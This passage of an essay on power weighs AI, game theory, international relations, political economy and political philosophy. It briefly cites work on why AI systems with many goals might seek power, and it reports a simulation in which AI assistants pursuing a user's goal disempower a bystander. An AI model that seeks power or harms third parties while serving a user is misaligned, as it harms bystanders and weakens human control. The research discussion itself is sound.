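In the model, the spending produces nothing else. This is roughly right for lawsuits and weapons, but an election campaign may inform voters, and a bribe transfers money rather than destroying it. When rivals compete by doing something useful, a contest for a fixed position can add to total wealth, as Pagano expected it to in industrial societies.

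### Power between opponents

In game theory, one can define power as the best result a player could get, given what everyone else is doing. In March 2021, Jacob Stavrianos used this definition in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* to prove a theorem about when power is scarce. Alex Turner, who mentored the work, had earlier studied why AI systems with many different goals might all seek power.

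Each player has a goal, drawn at random from a set of possible goals, and chooses an action. Let $\sigma$ be the strategies that all the players follow. Player $i$'s power is

$$\text{Power}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big],$$

where $t_i$ is the player's goal, $a_i$ the player's action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of the others and $r_i$ the reward. In words, one works out the best expected reward for each goal the player might have, holding the others' strategies fixed, and then averages over the goals.

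The theorem is that in a constant-sum game with total $c$,

$$\sum_i \text{Power}_i(\sigma)\ \ge\ c,$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The proof starts from the fact that the best reward a player could get is at least as large as the reward the player expects. The expected rewards add up to $c$, so the best possible rewards add up to at least $c$. The two sums are equal only if every player already expects the best reward they could get.

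Stavrianos illustrates the idea with chess. Two players cannot both win, but two beginners can both have the power to win, because each makes mistakes that a perfect opponent would exploit.

In a simpler game, players A and B each show one side of a coin. A gets 10 if the sides match, and B gets 10 if they differ.

| A shows heads | B shows heads | A's power | B's power | Sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
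| always | always | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 70% of the time | half the time | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| half the time | half the time | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If both always show heads, A wins every round, but B could win every round by switching to tails. Each therefore has a power of 10. In the second row, A favours heads, so B could win 70% of the time by always showing tails. A player who corrects a mistake like this takes away the opponent's opportunity. When A stops favouring heads, B's power falls from 7 to 5, while A's stays at 5.

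In this sense, better play makes power scarcer, but the theorem guarantees this only for the end point, not for every improvement along the way. Suppose B always shows heads while A plays at random, so that A's power is 10, B's is 5 and the sum is 15. If A switches to always showing heads, A's expected reward rises from 5 to 10. But B could now exploit A's predictable play, so B's power rises to 10 and the sum to 20.

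A reader of the post objected that the result was fairly obvious, since in a constant-sum game one player's better play leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious beforehand, and that the players' total power had at first seemed bound to be constant however they played. Many people believe something similar about power, but the theorem shows that even between complete opponents, total power is fixed only when nobody is making mistakes.

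The larger limitation is that the theorem shows power becoming constant-sum only among skilled players whose goals are already completely opposed. Stavrianos suggests a more general principle of "power-scarcity", by which one player's gain in power tends to come at another's expense, and expects power to become scarcer as agents get smarter. The theorem would imply this for people and advanced AI systems only if their goals were completely opposed.

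### When interests partly overlap

Stavrianos conjectures that if all players have identical rewards, their total power equals the sum of the most that each could have in the best case. This seems to need a further condition. Suppose two friends each get 10 if they both go to the beach, 4 if they both go to the cinema and nothing if they go to different places. If both are at the cinema, neither can do better than 4 by moving alone, so their power sums to 8. If both are at the beach, it sums to 20. Shared goals make it possible for both friends to gain power, but they still have to coordinate.

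Most real relationships fall between the coin game and the two friends, where the theorem does not apply, but experiments give some idea of what can happen. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small board with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach their own target squares, and boxes sometimes block the way. The assistant learns to help the user, and its training gives no weight to the bystander.

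Yang and colleagues measured power as empowerment, which is how much information a person's next three actions carry about the resulting state. Empowerment is zero if every choice leads to the same state, and two bits if four equally likely choices reliably lead to four different states. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of boards, depending on what the assistant could do and how it was trained. The difference between the two kinds of assistant was largest when the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. In that setting, an assistant that inferred and pursued the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of boards, compared with 27% for an assistant that maximised the user's own empowerment.

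On most of these boards, the user and bystander did not have opposing goals, and the layout did not force one to lose when the other gained. Whether that happened depended largely on the assistant's objective.

Whether someone counts as disempowered also depends on the comparison. On some boards, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box where it was because moving it never helped the user. The assistant took nothing away from the bystander, who still counts as disempowered because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Ben's defeat by Ana was ambiguous in the same way.

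Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. On 106 boards where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and did not significantly change it in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets. These are tiny simulated worlds with bystanders who never learn or resist, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to societies.

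Adding up power raises a further question, which is whether a gain for one person can make up for a loss to another. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, answer it openly. They propose that AI systems should aim to increase human power, and they define a person's power as

$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta},$$

where $V(g)$ is the person's chance of achieving a possible goal $g$ if they pursue it. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so unreliable options count for less. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of four goals has two bits of power, and someone who can choose among eight has three. Two people can both go from four goals to eight, so the definition sets no fixed total.

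Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores with a formula that penalises inequality. Its simplest version adds up $1/X$ for each person, where $X$ is the sum inside the logarithm, and a lower total is better. If two people can each achieve four goals, the total is $1/4+1/4=0.5$. If one can achieve eight and the other two, the total is $1/8+1/2=0.625$, which is worse, although the bits add up to four in both cases. No gain to the first person can make up for the second's fall from four goals to two, because the second person alone then contributes $1/2$, which keeps the total above 0.5.

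That is a value judgement, and people who care only about the total would reject it. But it shows that someone can accept that power grows, rather than being zero-sum, and still object to its concentration.

### An index for the AI industry

Outside formal models, nobody knows the full list of goals, actions and rewards, so measurement must rely on indirect signs. In 2025, researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to track how AI changes the balance of power among academia, civil society, technology companies and governments.

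The proposal follows Dahl in treating power as a relation between two parties. For each pair, it would record the sources of the first party's power, such as data, computing equipment or money, and the means it uses, such as laws or research funding. It would also record which parts of the other party's behaviour the first can affect, how strongly, and what each side would have to give up to exert or resist influence. Panels of experts would choose the indicators over several rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The proposal gives no scores, though its designers already see technology companies gaining power relative to the other groups.

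The index's basic entries would separately measure A's power over B and B's power over A, and both can rise together. For example, a government may pass stricter AI laws while it comes to depend more on AI companies for its own work. The entries can be combined into an overall profile of each group, but the designers warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. There is therefore no obvious way to add them up, and the index would not strictly measure either total power or each group's share of it.

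The index also measures only power over others. If AI gave every patient an accurate diagnosis at home, people could do much more for themselves, but the index would change only if someone's power over someone else changed. It could therefore show that companies had gained influence over citizens, but not whether those citizens had become better or worse able to run their own lives.

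## How wealth turns into power, and when that blocks shared gains

People turn money into power when they hire lobbyists, lawyers or soldiers, and power into money when they use public office to collect taxes and award contracts. Gilpin thought both happen constantly. If wealth buys power, and power matters mainly relative to a rival's, a deal that makes both sides richer can still leave one weaker. That side may have good reason to refuse it.

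### States that turn down joint gains

In the 1980s, scholars including Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod argued that states can cooperate even though no world government enforces their agreements. They modelled the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which states are tempted to cheat. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, gives a typical version. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always cheat, but only 3 if both always cooperate. Players therefore have a reason to cooperate if they expect to keep meeting and can punish cheats later. International institutions can help by supplying information and making promises more credible.

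Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that states fear cheating but also fear that a partner who keeps every promise will gain more than they do. Grieco quotes Kenneth Waltz, who wrote in 1979 that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" because, if the gains split two to one, the state that gains more might use its extra share to damage or destroy the other.

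This is a weaker claim than some realists make. John Mearsheimer, whom Read quotes, holds that every state's overriding goal is to maximise its share of world power. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind, though not all of them want to get ahead.

Grieco gives each state a sensitivity to gaps in gains. If a state gains $V$ and its partner gains more, $W$, the value of the deal to the state is

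$$U = V - k\,(W-V),$$

where $k$ is the sensitivity. Suppose a trade agreement would give state A 20 and state B 10. B values the agreement at $10-10k$, so it signs if $k$ is below 1 and refuses if $k$ is above 1. With a very large $k$, B hardly cares about its own gain and looks only at the gap. A can rescue the agreement by handing over 5 of its 20. Both then gain 15, and B signs however large $k$ is.

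According to Grieco's notes, a plan for European economic and monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976, apparently because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining disproportionately. Special subsidies later attracted Italy and Ireland to its successor, the European Monetary System. Grieco also reports that around 1970 Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry, which helped win Norway over to a proposed Nordic economic union.

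These cases fit Grieco's account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which a government cares only about its own gains and complains that its partner is doing better because complaining earns it a subsidy. The cases do show that transfers can repair a lopsided deal between governments that each keep their own treasury and can walk out, but most people who depend on a payment are not in that position.

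### More than two states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that a concern for relative gains does not always impede cooperation as much as people usually assume. It impedes cooperation between two states, but much less if their situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and it matters even less when there are more than two states.

The trade agreement illustrates why. Suppose that B cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all other states, and that states outside the agreement gain nothing. With $n$ states, B's relative gain is $10 - 20/(n-1)$.

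| Number of states | Average gain of the others | B's relative gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20 | −10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

If there are ten states and B signs a deal that gives A the larger gain, B falls behind A but moves ahead of the other eight. If B refuses, A may make the same deal with one of them, and B will fall behind two states instead of one. So a state that cares mainly about its ranking can have a strong reason to sign an unequal deal.

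The calculation assumes that B worries about all nine other states equally. If only A has an army on B's border, the presence of the other eight does little to reassure B. Grieco made a similar objection in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), arguing that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with an additional proof of the central result, but he had already allowed that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. The two-state result is therefore the relevant one for rivals who mainly worry about each other, such as the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

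### When force is cheap

In the formula above, $k$ describes what a state wants. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, proposed that the concern for relative gains comes instead from the constraints a state faces, above all the cost of using force. Economists similarly assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, and they explain why the two behave differently by pointing to their different markets.

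Suppose states A and B each have 100 and care only about their own wealth. They are equally strong, so each would have a 50% chance of winning a war and taking the combined 200, minus the war's costs, and neither attacks. A trade agreement would raise A to 120 and B to 110. But suppose A could use its lead of 10 to build a better army, which would give it a 60% chance of winning a war and taking the combined 230.

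If a war costs each side 5, A can expect $0.6\times 230-5=133$ from attacking, compared with 120 from keeping the peace. B can expect 87 from the war, or 97 if it pays A 13 not to attack. Both are less than the 100 B has without the agreement, so B refuses the agreement and the two states give up a joint gain of 30.

If each side would lose 30 in a war, A can expect only 108 from attacking. It prefers to keep its 120, so B can safely sign and have 110.

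B wants the same thing in both cases, and the only difference is how damaging war would be. An observer who saw B refuse might think B cared about relative gains for their own sake, when B was only protecting what it had. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* therefore argues that participants in the debate mistake effects for causes. The post also points out that repeating a prisoner's dilemma helps only if both players survive to the next round, so a state that can eliminate its partner isn't playing a repeated game.

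Powell's argument seems the most useful of the three for comparing societies, because it predicts when relative gains will matter rather than assuming they always do. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. One might be that A could use its lead to bully B in later trade talks without threatening war.

### Power about what?

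David Baldwin's objection that power is always power over someone about something applies to the numerical example, which assumed, without explaining why, that a lead of 10 would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If A's chance had instead equalled its share of the combined wealth, about 52%, attacking would have brought A 120 minus the cost of the war. A would then never have attacked, and B could have signed even if war cost little.

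So the threat from a partner's larger gain depends on how well that gain converts into a particular kind of power. A state that earns more from selling wheat may be no better at taking a province, and a lead in computer chips may matter for missiles but hardly at all for fishing disputes. Baldwin thought that the resources behind power are much harder to convert from one use to another than money is, because politics has no general currency. If he is right, states often have less to fear from a partner's larger gain than Waltz's warning suggests.

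According to Grieco's notes, Keohane expected relative gains to obstruct cooperation only when states pursue positional goods such as status, while Charles Lipson expected states to be sensitive to them only in security matters. On either view, most trade avoids this problem, but it is harder to say whether a technology with both commercial and military uses does.

Inside a country, police and courts deter people from using force against each other. By Powell's argument, citizens should therefore have less reason than states to fear each other's gains. But whoever controls the government also controls the police and courts, and can lose that control without a war, so rulers may fear their subjects' gains.

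### Rulers who block growth

Some rulers hold back economic growth even though it would give them more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, attribute this to what they call the political replacement effect. New technologies and institutions can make a ruler easier to replace, and a ruler who loses office can no longer collect taxes.

In their model, the ruler decides in each period whether to adopt a change that multiplies output by $\alpha$, a number greater than 1. Everyone then learns how costly it would be to replace the ruler, and the citizens decide whether to do so. Whoever is then in office collects taxes. A deposed ruler gets nothing from then on, and a new ruler always adopts the change.

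If the ruler has adopted the change, citizens gain no extra output by replacing them. They do so only if the cost of replacement is negative, which happens when the ruler is so incompetent that removal is an improvement. If the ruler has blocked the change, replacement also brings the growth that citizens missed, so they will accept a cost of up to $\alpha-1$.

The cost is partly random, and on average it reflects the ruler's advantage over challengers, $\mu$. When nothing changes, the advantage is larger by a factor $\gamma$. The chance of staying in office is then

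$$\tfrac12+\mu \ \text{ after adopting, and }\ \tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(\alpha-1)\ \text{ after blocking,}$$

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. The ruler adopts the change if

$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12+\mu\right)\ \ge\ \tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(\alpha-1).$$

Suppose the change raises output by 15%, $\gamma$ is 2.5, and being in office is worth 100 without growth and 115 with it.

| Ruler's advantage $\mu$ | Chance of staying if ruler adopts | Chance of staying if ruler blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
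|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 57.5 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 85% | 80.5 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 115 | 100 |

A ruler with no advantage adopts the change because citizens would otherwise replace them with someone who will. A completely secure ruler adopts it because it gives them more to tax without threatening their position. The ruler in the middle row, who is fairly safe as long as nothing changes, blocks it. Society then misses a 15% rise in output because the ruler would have lost an expected 4.5.

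In this example, the middle ruler accepts the change once it would raise output by about 18%, because there would be more to tax and citizens would have more reason to remove a ruler who refused. Rulers will therefore tend to block small improvements more readily than large ones, if both would disturb their hold on office equally. But a large change may well disturb it more, which would mean a higher $\gamma$ in the model.

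### Why change makes rulers easier to replace

The model depends on $\gamma$ being well above 1. If change did not erode the ruler's advantage, no ruler would block it, because growth raises tax revenue and pleases the citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons why change might erode that advantage.

Wealth turns into power most directly when its owners spend it to challenge those who rule. New technology often enriches people outside the ruling group, as industry enriched factory owners, and gives them the means to do this. The ruler may be richer than before and still lose power, because the rivals have gained more.

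Rulers also know which subjects are dangerous. Suppose a king has 100 soldiers and ten regions, and only two regions have ever rebelled. He can post 50 soldiers in each. If railways and factories then create new winners and losers, he no longer knows where the next revolt will come from and has to post 10 in every region.

Selection also matters. A ruler who has survived for years has shown they can rule under existing conditions, but may be worse than a challenger once conditions change.

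Rulers have more to lose if office also brings income that doesn't grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. Suppose the change would raise output by 20%, and the middle ruler's chance of staying in office is 70% after adopting it and 80% after blocking it. If taxes are the ruler's only income, adopting is worth $0.7\times120=84$ and blocking is worth $0.8\times100=80$, so the ruler adopts. If office also brings rents worth 200, adopting is worth $0.7\times320=224$ and blocking is worth $0.8\times300=240$, so the ruler blocks. A better-educated workforce has the opposite effect, because it makes industry more valuable relative to land. But educated people may find it easier to organise, so a ruler may prefer not to educate them.

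A foreign threat can make rulers accept change they would otherwise block. The middle ruler in the table blocks growth for fear of losing power at home, since blocking is worth 85 and adopting 80.5. Now suppose a neighbour may invade and depose the ruler, and the country has a 60% chance of escaping invasion if it stagnates and 69% if it grows. Blocking is then worth $85\times0.6=51$ and adopting $80.5\times0.69\approx 55.5$, so the ruler adopts. Competition for power thus sometimes leads to shared gains, as Pagano also thought.

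### Why nobody can pay off the losers

The obvious remedy is to compensate the middle ruler, who loses only 4.5 by adopting the change. If citizens promised a deposed ruler a pension of 20, the 30% risk of losing office would make that promise worth 6 on average. Adopting would then be worth 86.5 to the ruler, more than the 85 from blocking, and the citizens would still keep most of the growth.

But the pension would be due only after the ruler had lost power. The citizens or the new ruler would then decide whether to pay it, and they would no longer need the old ruler's consent. A ruler who foresees this will treat the promise as worthless and block the change. Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem, because a ruler still in power can take the money and block the change anyway.

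Economists call the optimistic view the Coase theorem. If people can bargain freely and enforce their agreements, they should reach the arrangement with the largest total gain, whoever starts out with which rights. The political version holds that societies should likewise adopt efficient policies whoever holds power. Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that this fails because the state enforces private contracts, but no higher authority enforces the state's own promises. So rulers can't bind themselves not to seize what investors build if they keep power, or bind their successors to compensate them if they give it up.

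The same problem appears between states. In the earlier example, A would gladly have promised B never to use its new army, because the promise would have secured a gain of 20. But B knew that A would later do better by breaking it. The faster power shifts, the more the declining side loses by waiting, and the less any promise can reassure it.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, tested how far this difficulty prevents efficient agreements. Players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when only some players could commit, and when they had to redistribute political power to make use of those commitments. Laboratory players don't risk exile or prison, so the experiment is better evidence for the argument's logic than for its importance in politics.

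The powerful sometimes have reasons to keep their promises. A new government may honour an old ruler's pension because it wants future rulers to leave quietly, or because its creditors are watching. But a promise is most reliable when the losers keep some power of their own, such as a veto or seats in a legislature, so that breaking it would harm whoever broke it. A payment is much less secure when it depends on the recipients' goodwill towards the payer or on the payer's conscience. This supports the extra premise needed in the argument about AI, that influence comes partly from the authority to decide whether a payment continues.

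### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the spread of industry in the nineteenth century. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set to 100.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| United States | 9 | 21 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
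| Italy | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Spain | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |

Tsar Nicholas I of Russia allowed only one railway line between 1825 and 1855. Historians report that his government feared factories would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and railways would help them travel. Emperor Francis I of Austria turned down plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and his empire got its first line only after he died in 1835. Both monarchies had few formal limits on their power and aristocracies that drew large incomes from serfs, so they had much to lose.

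Russia and Austria both changed course after a shock. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II freed the serfs and began a large programme of railway building. The revolution of 1848 prompted a similar change in Austria. The earlier fears about industry proved reasonable, at least in Russia, where it brought unrest to the cities and a revolution followed in 1905.

Britain's landowners, who still controlled politics in the early nineteenth century, contributed little to industrialisation but did not resist it. They sat securely in the House of Lords and gave up power gradually, through reforms that extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Many also had money in trade, and few feudal obligations remained for them to protect. In the United States, by contrast, elites were weak and faced so much political competition that they could not have blocked industry safely.

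Prussia's landed aristocrats, the Junkers, could accept industry because they kept enough political power to secure their own compensation. In the first half of the nineteenth century they opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism, but from the 1850s they allied themselves with the rising industrial class. Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes in a federal council, which let the Junkers block national laws they disliked, and from the late 1870s they obtained protection for their farm products.

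Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade for two centuries, but an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853 and showed them how vulnerable they were. The reformers who took over in 1868 industrialised the country quickly while stripping the great lords of their powers and concentrating power in the central government. They left much of industry to a few families with close ties to the state.

The British and German cases are the best evidence that power mattered more than income. Industry tended to lower the value of land, so if groups simply protected their incomes, landowners everywhere would have fought it. Those who expected to stay in power mostly didn't, presumably because they could use that power to claim part of the gains.

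The cases aren't a strict test of the model. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation speculative and say that researchers still need to measure how much political competition elites faced. The model also takes the security of elites as given, although the Junkers created theirs by forming a coalition. Blocking explains only part of Bairoch's figures, since Italy and Spain ended up close to Russia and Austria-Hungary, and Acemoglu and Robinson don't describe rulers blocking industry there. Still, the statements from Vienna and St Petersburg are strong evidence that some rulers refused growth because they expected it to weaken their power.

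### How far money buys policy

Tsars and emperors ruled without elections. In a democracy, everyone has one vote however rich they are, so the question is how much extra influence money buys.

The best-known attempt to measure this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of the population. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

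Gilens and Page found that proposed changes that one in five affluent Americans supported became policy about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% for changes that four in five supported. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. Many newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

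In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien later reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the two income groups took the same side on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. With so few cases, that gap could easily arise by chance even if the two groups had equal influence. Such close agreement also makes it hard for any statistical method to separate the effects of the two groups' views.

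But frequent agreement doesn't show that people in the middle have influence, since they may only have what Dowding calls luck, which is getting what they want without influencing the outcome. If two groups agree nine times out of ten, the one without influence will nearly always seem well represented, and its lack of influence will show only when the two disagree. So the critics have weakened the evidence for oligarchy more than they have shown that influence is equal.

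Both studies also leave out much of what people worry about. Someone at the 90th percentile may be a senior engineer or a dentist, not the owner of a large company, and surveys reach too few very rich people to show how often they get the policies they want. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals already under discussion, so the data omit the issues that Bachrach and Baratz thought the powerful keep off the agenda. Gilens and Page found that organised interest groups, a large part of them business groups, had an independent effect. Even so, the preferences of all the groups they studied explained only about 7% of the variation in which changes became law.

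The richer side doesn't win every political fight. Residents of many American towns have opposed data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, complaining about electricity bills, water use and noise. They have sometimes stopped projects that some of the richest companies in the world wanted.

But money has less influence in a local planning dispute, because the question is public and residents can see what it means for their town. A company is more likely to get its way when it negotiates the details of a regulation that few people follow, or when a government depends on its products. A town that turns away a data centre also controls only its own land, so the company can build in another town. The company still owns the computers and decides what they do.

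## Why unequal influence may be wrong even when nobody is poor

Premise 4 of the argument about AI is that losing power harms people even if their consumption rises. Someone could accept that AI will concentrate power and still reject this premise. They might say that if everyone has good housing, food and medical care, it doesn't matter that a few people have far more of everything, including influence.

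The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a general view of this kind in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same, a position now called sufficiency. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If they share it equally, each gets four and all ten die, while an unequal division can save eight.

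Another argument against equality is the levelling-down objection. Suppose half a population has a wellbeing of 200 and the other half 100, and a disaster brings the first half down to 100. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say the disaster made things better in one respect, although it helped nobody. Egalitarians can answer that the losses far outweigh this improvement. Critics find it absurd to say that anything improved. Some of them prefer the priority view, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are, however they compare with others.

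On either view, a person whose income rises from 50 to 100 while someone else's rises to 900 seems to have no complaint. But someone who holds a sufficiency view has to specify what people need enough of. Frankfurt was writing about money. If people also need enough control over their own lives, a rich population could still lack it. And how much a person has of some goods depends on how much others have.

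### Levelling down votes

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued in 2006 that levelling down can help the worse-off when a good's value to its owner depends on how much others have. Tyssedal quotes their claim that levelling down "benefits absolutely, in some respect" those who would otherwise have less.

Votes are probably the clearest example. If one of three voters has three votes and the other two have one each, the first decides everything and the others can never change the result. Suppose the first voter loses two votes. If all three vote independently and at random, each can now change the result half the time, even though the other two still have only one vote each.

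If this is right, one doesn't need to value equality for its own sake to want equal shares of such goods. As *Priority and Position* puts it, anyone who cares about people's absolute wellbeing has a reason to equalise these goods. Cass likewise describes an argument that supporters of priority and sufficiency should favour a fairly equal distribution of positional goods.

Tyssedal thinks Brighouse and Swift's general claim is false. If ten people compete for three jobs that go to the best educated, reducing the top three's lead without changing the order does not change who gets them. If everyone had the same education, employers would need another way to choose, which might favour the same three people, and seven would still miss out.

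This objection works when a prize depends only on rank, but a smaller gap often improves the weaker side's chances even if it stays behind. In Tullock's model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a campaign that spends 10 against 90 has a 10% chance. If a law caps each side's spending at 30, the weaker campaign's chance rises to 25% and the stronger one's falls from 90% to 75%. This isn't levelling down, because the weaker campaign gains. The levelling-down objection therefore has little force against limits on political influence, although it may still apply to limits on income.

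### Rawls and the worth of political liberties

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. A rich person and a poor person may have the same legal right to travel, but the right is worth more to the one who can afford a ticket. Rawls accepted such differences if the inequalities behind them left the poorest with more than any alternative would.

Rawls made an exception for political liberties, such as voting and standing for office. He thought a just society must protect their "fair value", so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence decisions whatever their wealth. *Equal Political Liberties* (Freiman, 2012) quotes his reason, "the limited space of the public political forum". If everyone's income doubles, everyone may be able to travel twice as much, but voters can't listen to twice as many speeches. People with relatively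 more money can crowd out the rest, however much the rest have.

Rawls wanted to protect political liberties mainly because a fair political process helps to produce just laws. He didn't think politics was the highest form of life, and he expected most people to spend little time on it. He rejected a similar guarantee for every liberty because he expected disputes over the payments to divide society. Someone whose religion requires long pilgrimages, for example, would need much more money than someone whose religion requires little.

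Income support alone would not satisfy Rawls. He rejected what he called welfare-state capitalism partly because it lets a few people own most productive property and so control much of political life. He also held that a government may not take away some people's political liberties to make the economy grow faster. He gave liberty this priority only under reasonably favourable conditions, so a starving country would not have to put elections before food. A society made rich by AI would presumably meet those conditions.

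Rawls's argument requires influence to be win-lose, in Drissen's terms, but not zero-sum, so the total amount can change. The philosopher John Tomasi wrote that the value of political liberties has "zero-sum characteristics". Layman (2015), in *The Fair Value of Economic Liberty*, replies that when a rich person gains political influence, the total influence people exert may well rise. The problem is only that some people have much less because others have more.

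Freiman shares Rawls's aim but doubts that reducing economic inequality will achieve it, because people need both the means and a motive to buy political power. The rich could buy far more combs than the poor, but they don't, because they have no use for the extra combs. A factory owner who can earn 100 by expanding the factory or gain 60 by lobbying for a special privilege will expand. If a tax takes half the profit but none of the privilege's value, expanding is worth only 50, and the owner will lobby instead.

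Freiman leaves the size of this effect to social science. Even a large effect would count only against one method of protecting fair value, not against the goal. A government could make the privilege harder to buy, for example by regulating lobbying, and leave the factory's profits alone.

### The kindly master

Some philosophers object to unequal power even when the powerful never use it. In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit describes a Roman image of a slave whose gentle, gullible master lets the slave do almost anything. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because the slave could act only as long as the master allowed it. American colonists made a similar complaint in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the colonies, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

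Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination more exactly. Someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates the choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions, but lets them speak freely at election time, still dominates them.

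Pettit is concerned with such power only when it affects the basic liberties, which are choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough protection in these choices if they can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A person can be dominated without feeling afraid or even knowing about the other's power. Someone who learns years later that an official could have had them arrested at any time was unfree even while they felt safe.

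Suppose a company that owns most of a country's AI systems pays every resident 5,000 a month, and can stop any individual's payment without giving a reason. Residents may hesitate to criticise the company. Raising the payment to 10,000 doesn't reduce the company's power, and it gives each resident more to lose. But if residents had a legal right to the payment that independent courts could enforce, they could criticise the company safely even if the payment stayed at 5,000.

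Defenders of the rival view, that freedom is the absence of interference, can explain some of this. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, for example, also count the risk of future interference, so the slave is less free on their view too if the master might turn cruel. People also change their behaviour to avoid trouble, as when someone praises a bad-tempered spouse excessively to keep the peace (Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). The two views disagree most clearly when the master is certain to remain kind, because only Pettit would still call the slave unfree. Nobody can be certain that a company or government will remain kind when its leaders will change, so both views give people who depend on one a reason to want protection.

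Pettit's account supports premise 4 without relying on a fixed total of power. A law that stops employers from firing people for their opinions takes some power from employers, but it doesn't subject anyone else to another person's will, and it can protect every worker at once. The account also doesn't require equal wealth or influence, because a billionaire who can't interfere with a neighbour's basic liberties doesn't dominate the neighbour.

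### Standing below others

Relational egalitarians think equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, and only secondarily about how much each person has. Elizabeth Anderson's article *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is the best-known statement of this view. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) summarises the goal of such theories as fair social relations and an end to hierarchies of status and power. It adds that equal relations depend partly on material equality.

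Niko Kolodny argues that everyone has a claim not to be set beneath another person. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, this can happen in three ways: one person may be under another's power, may have less power than another over third parties, or may receive less respect and courtesy for no good reason. Suppose two neighbours can't interfere with each other, but one can get a planning decision reversed with a phone call and the other can't. Neither dominates the other, but Kolodny can object to the difference in their influence over what happens to everyone else.

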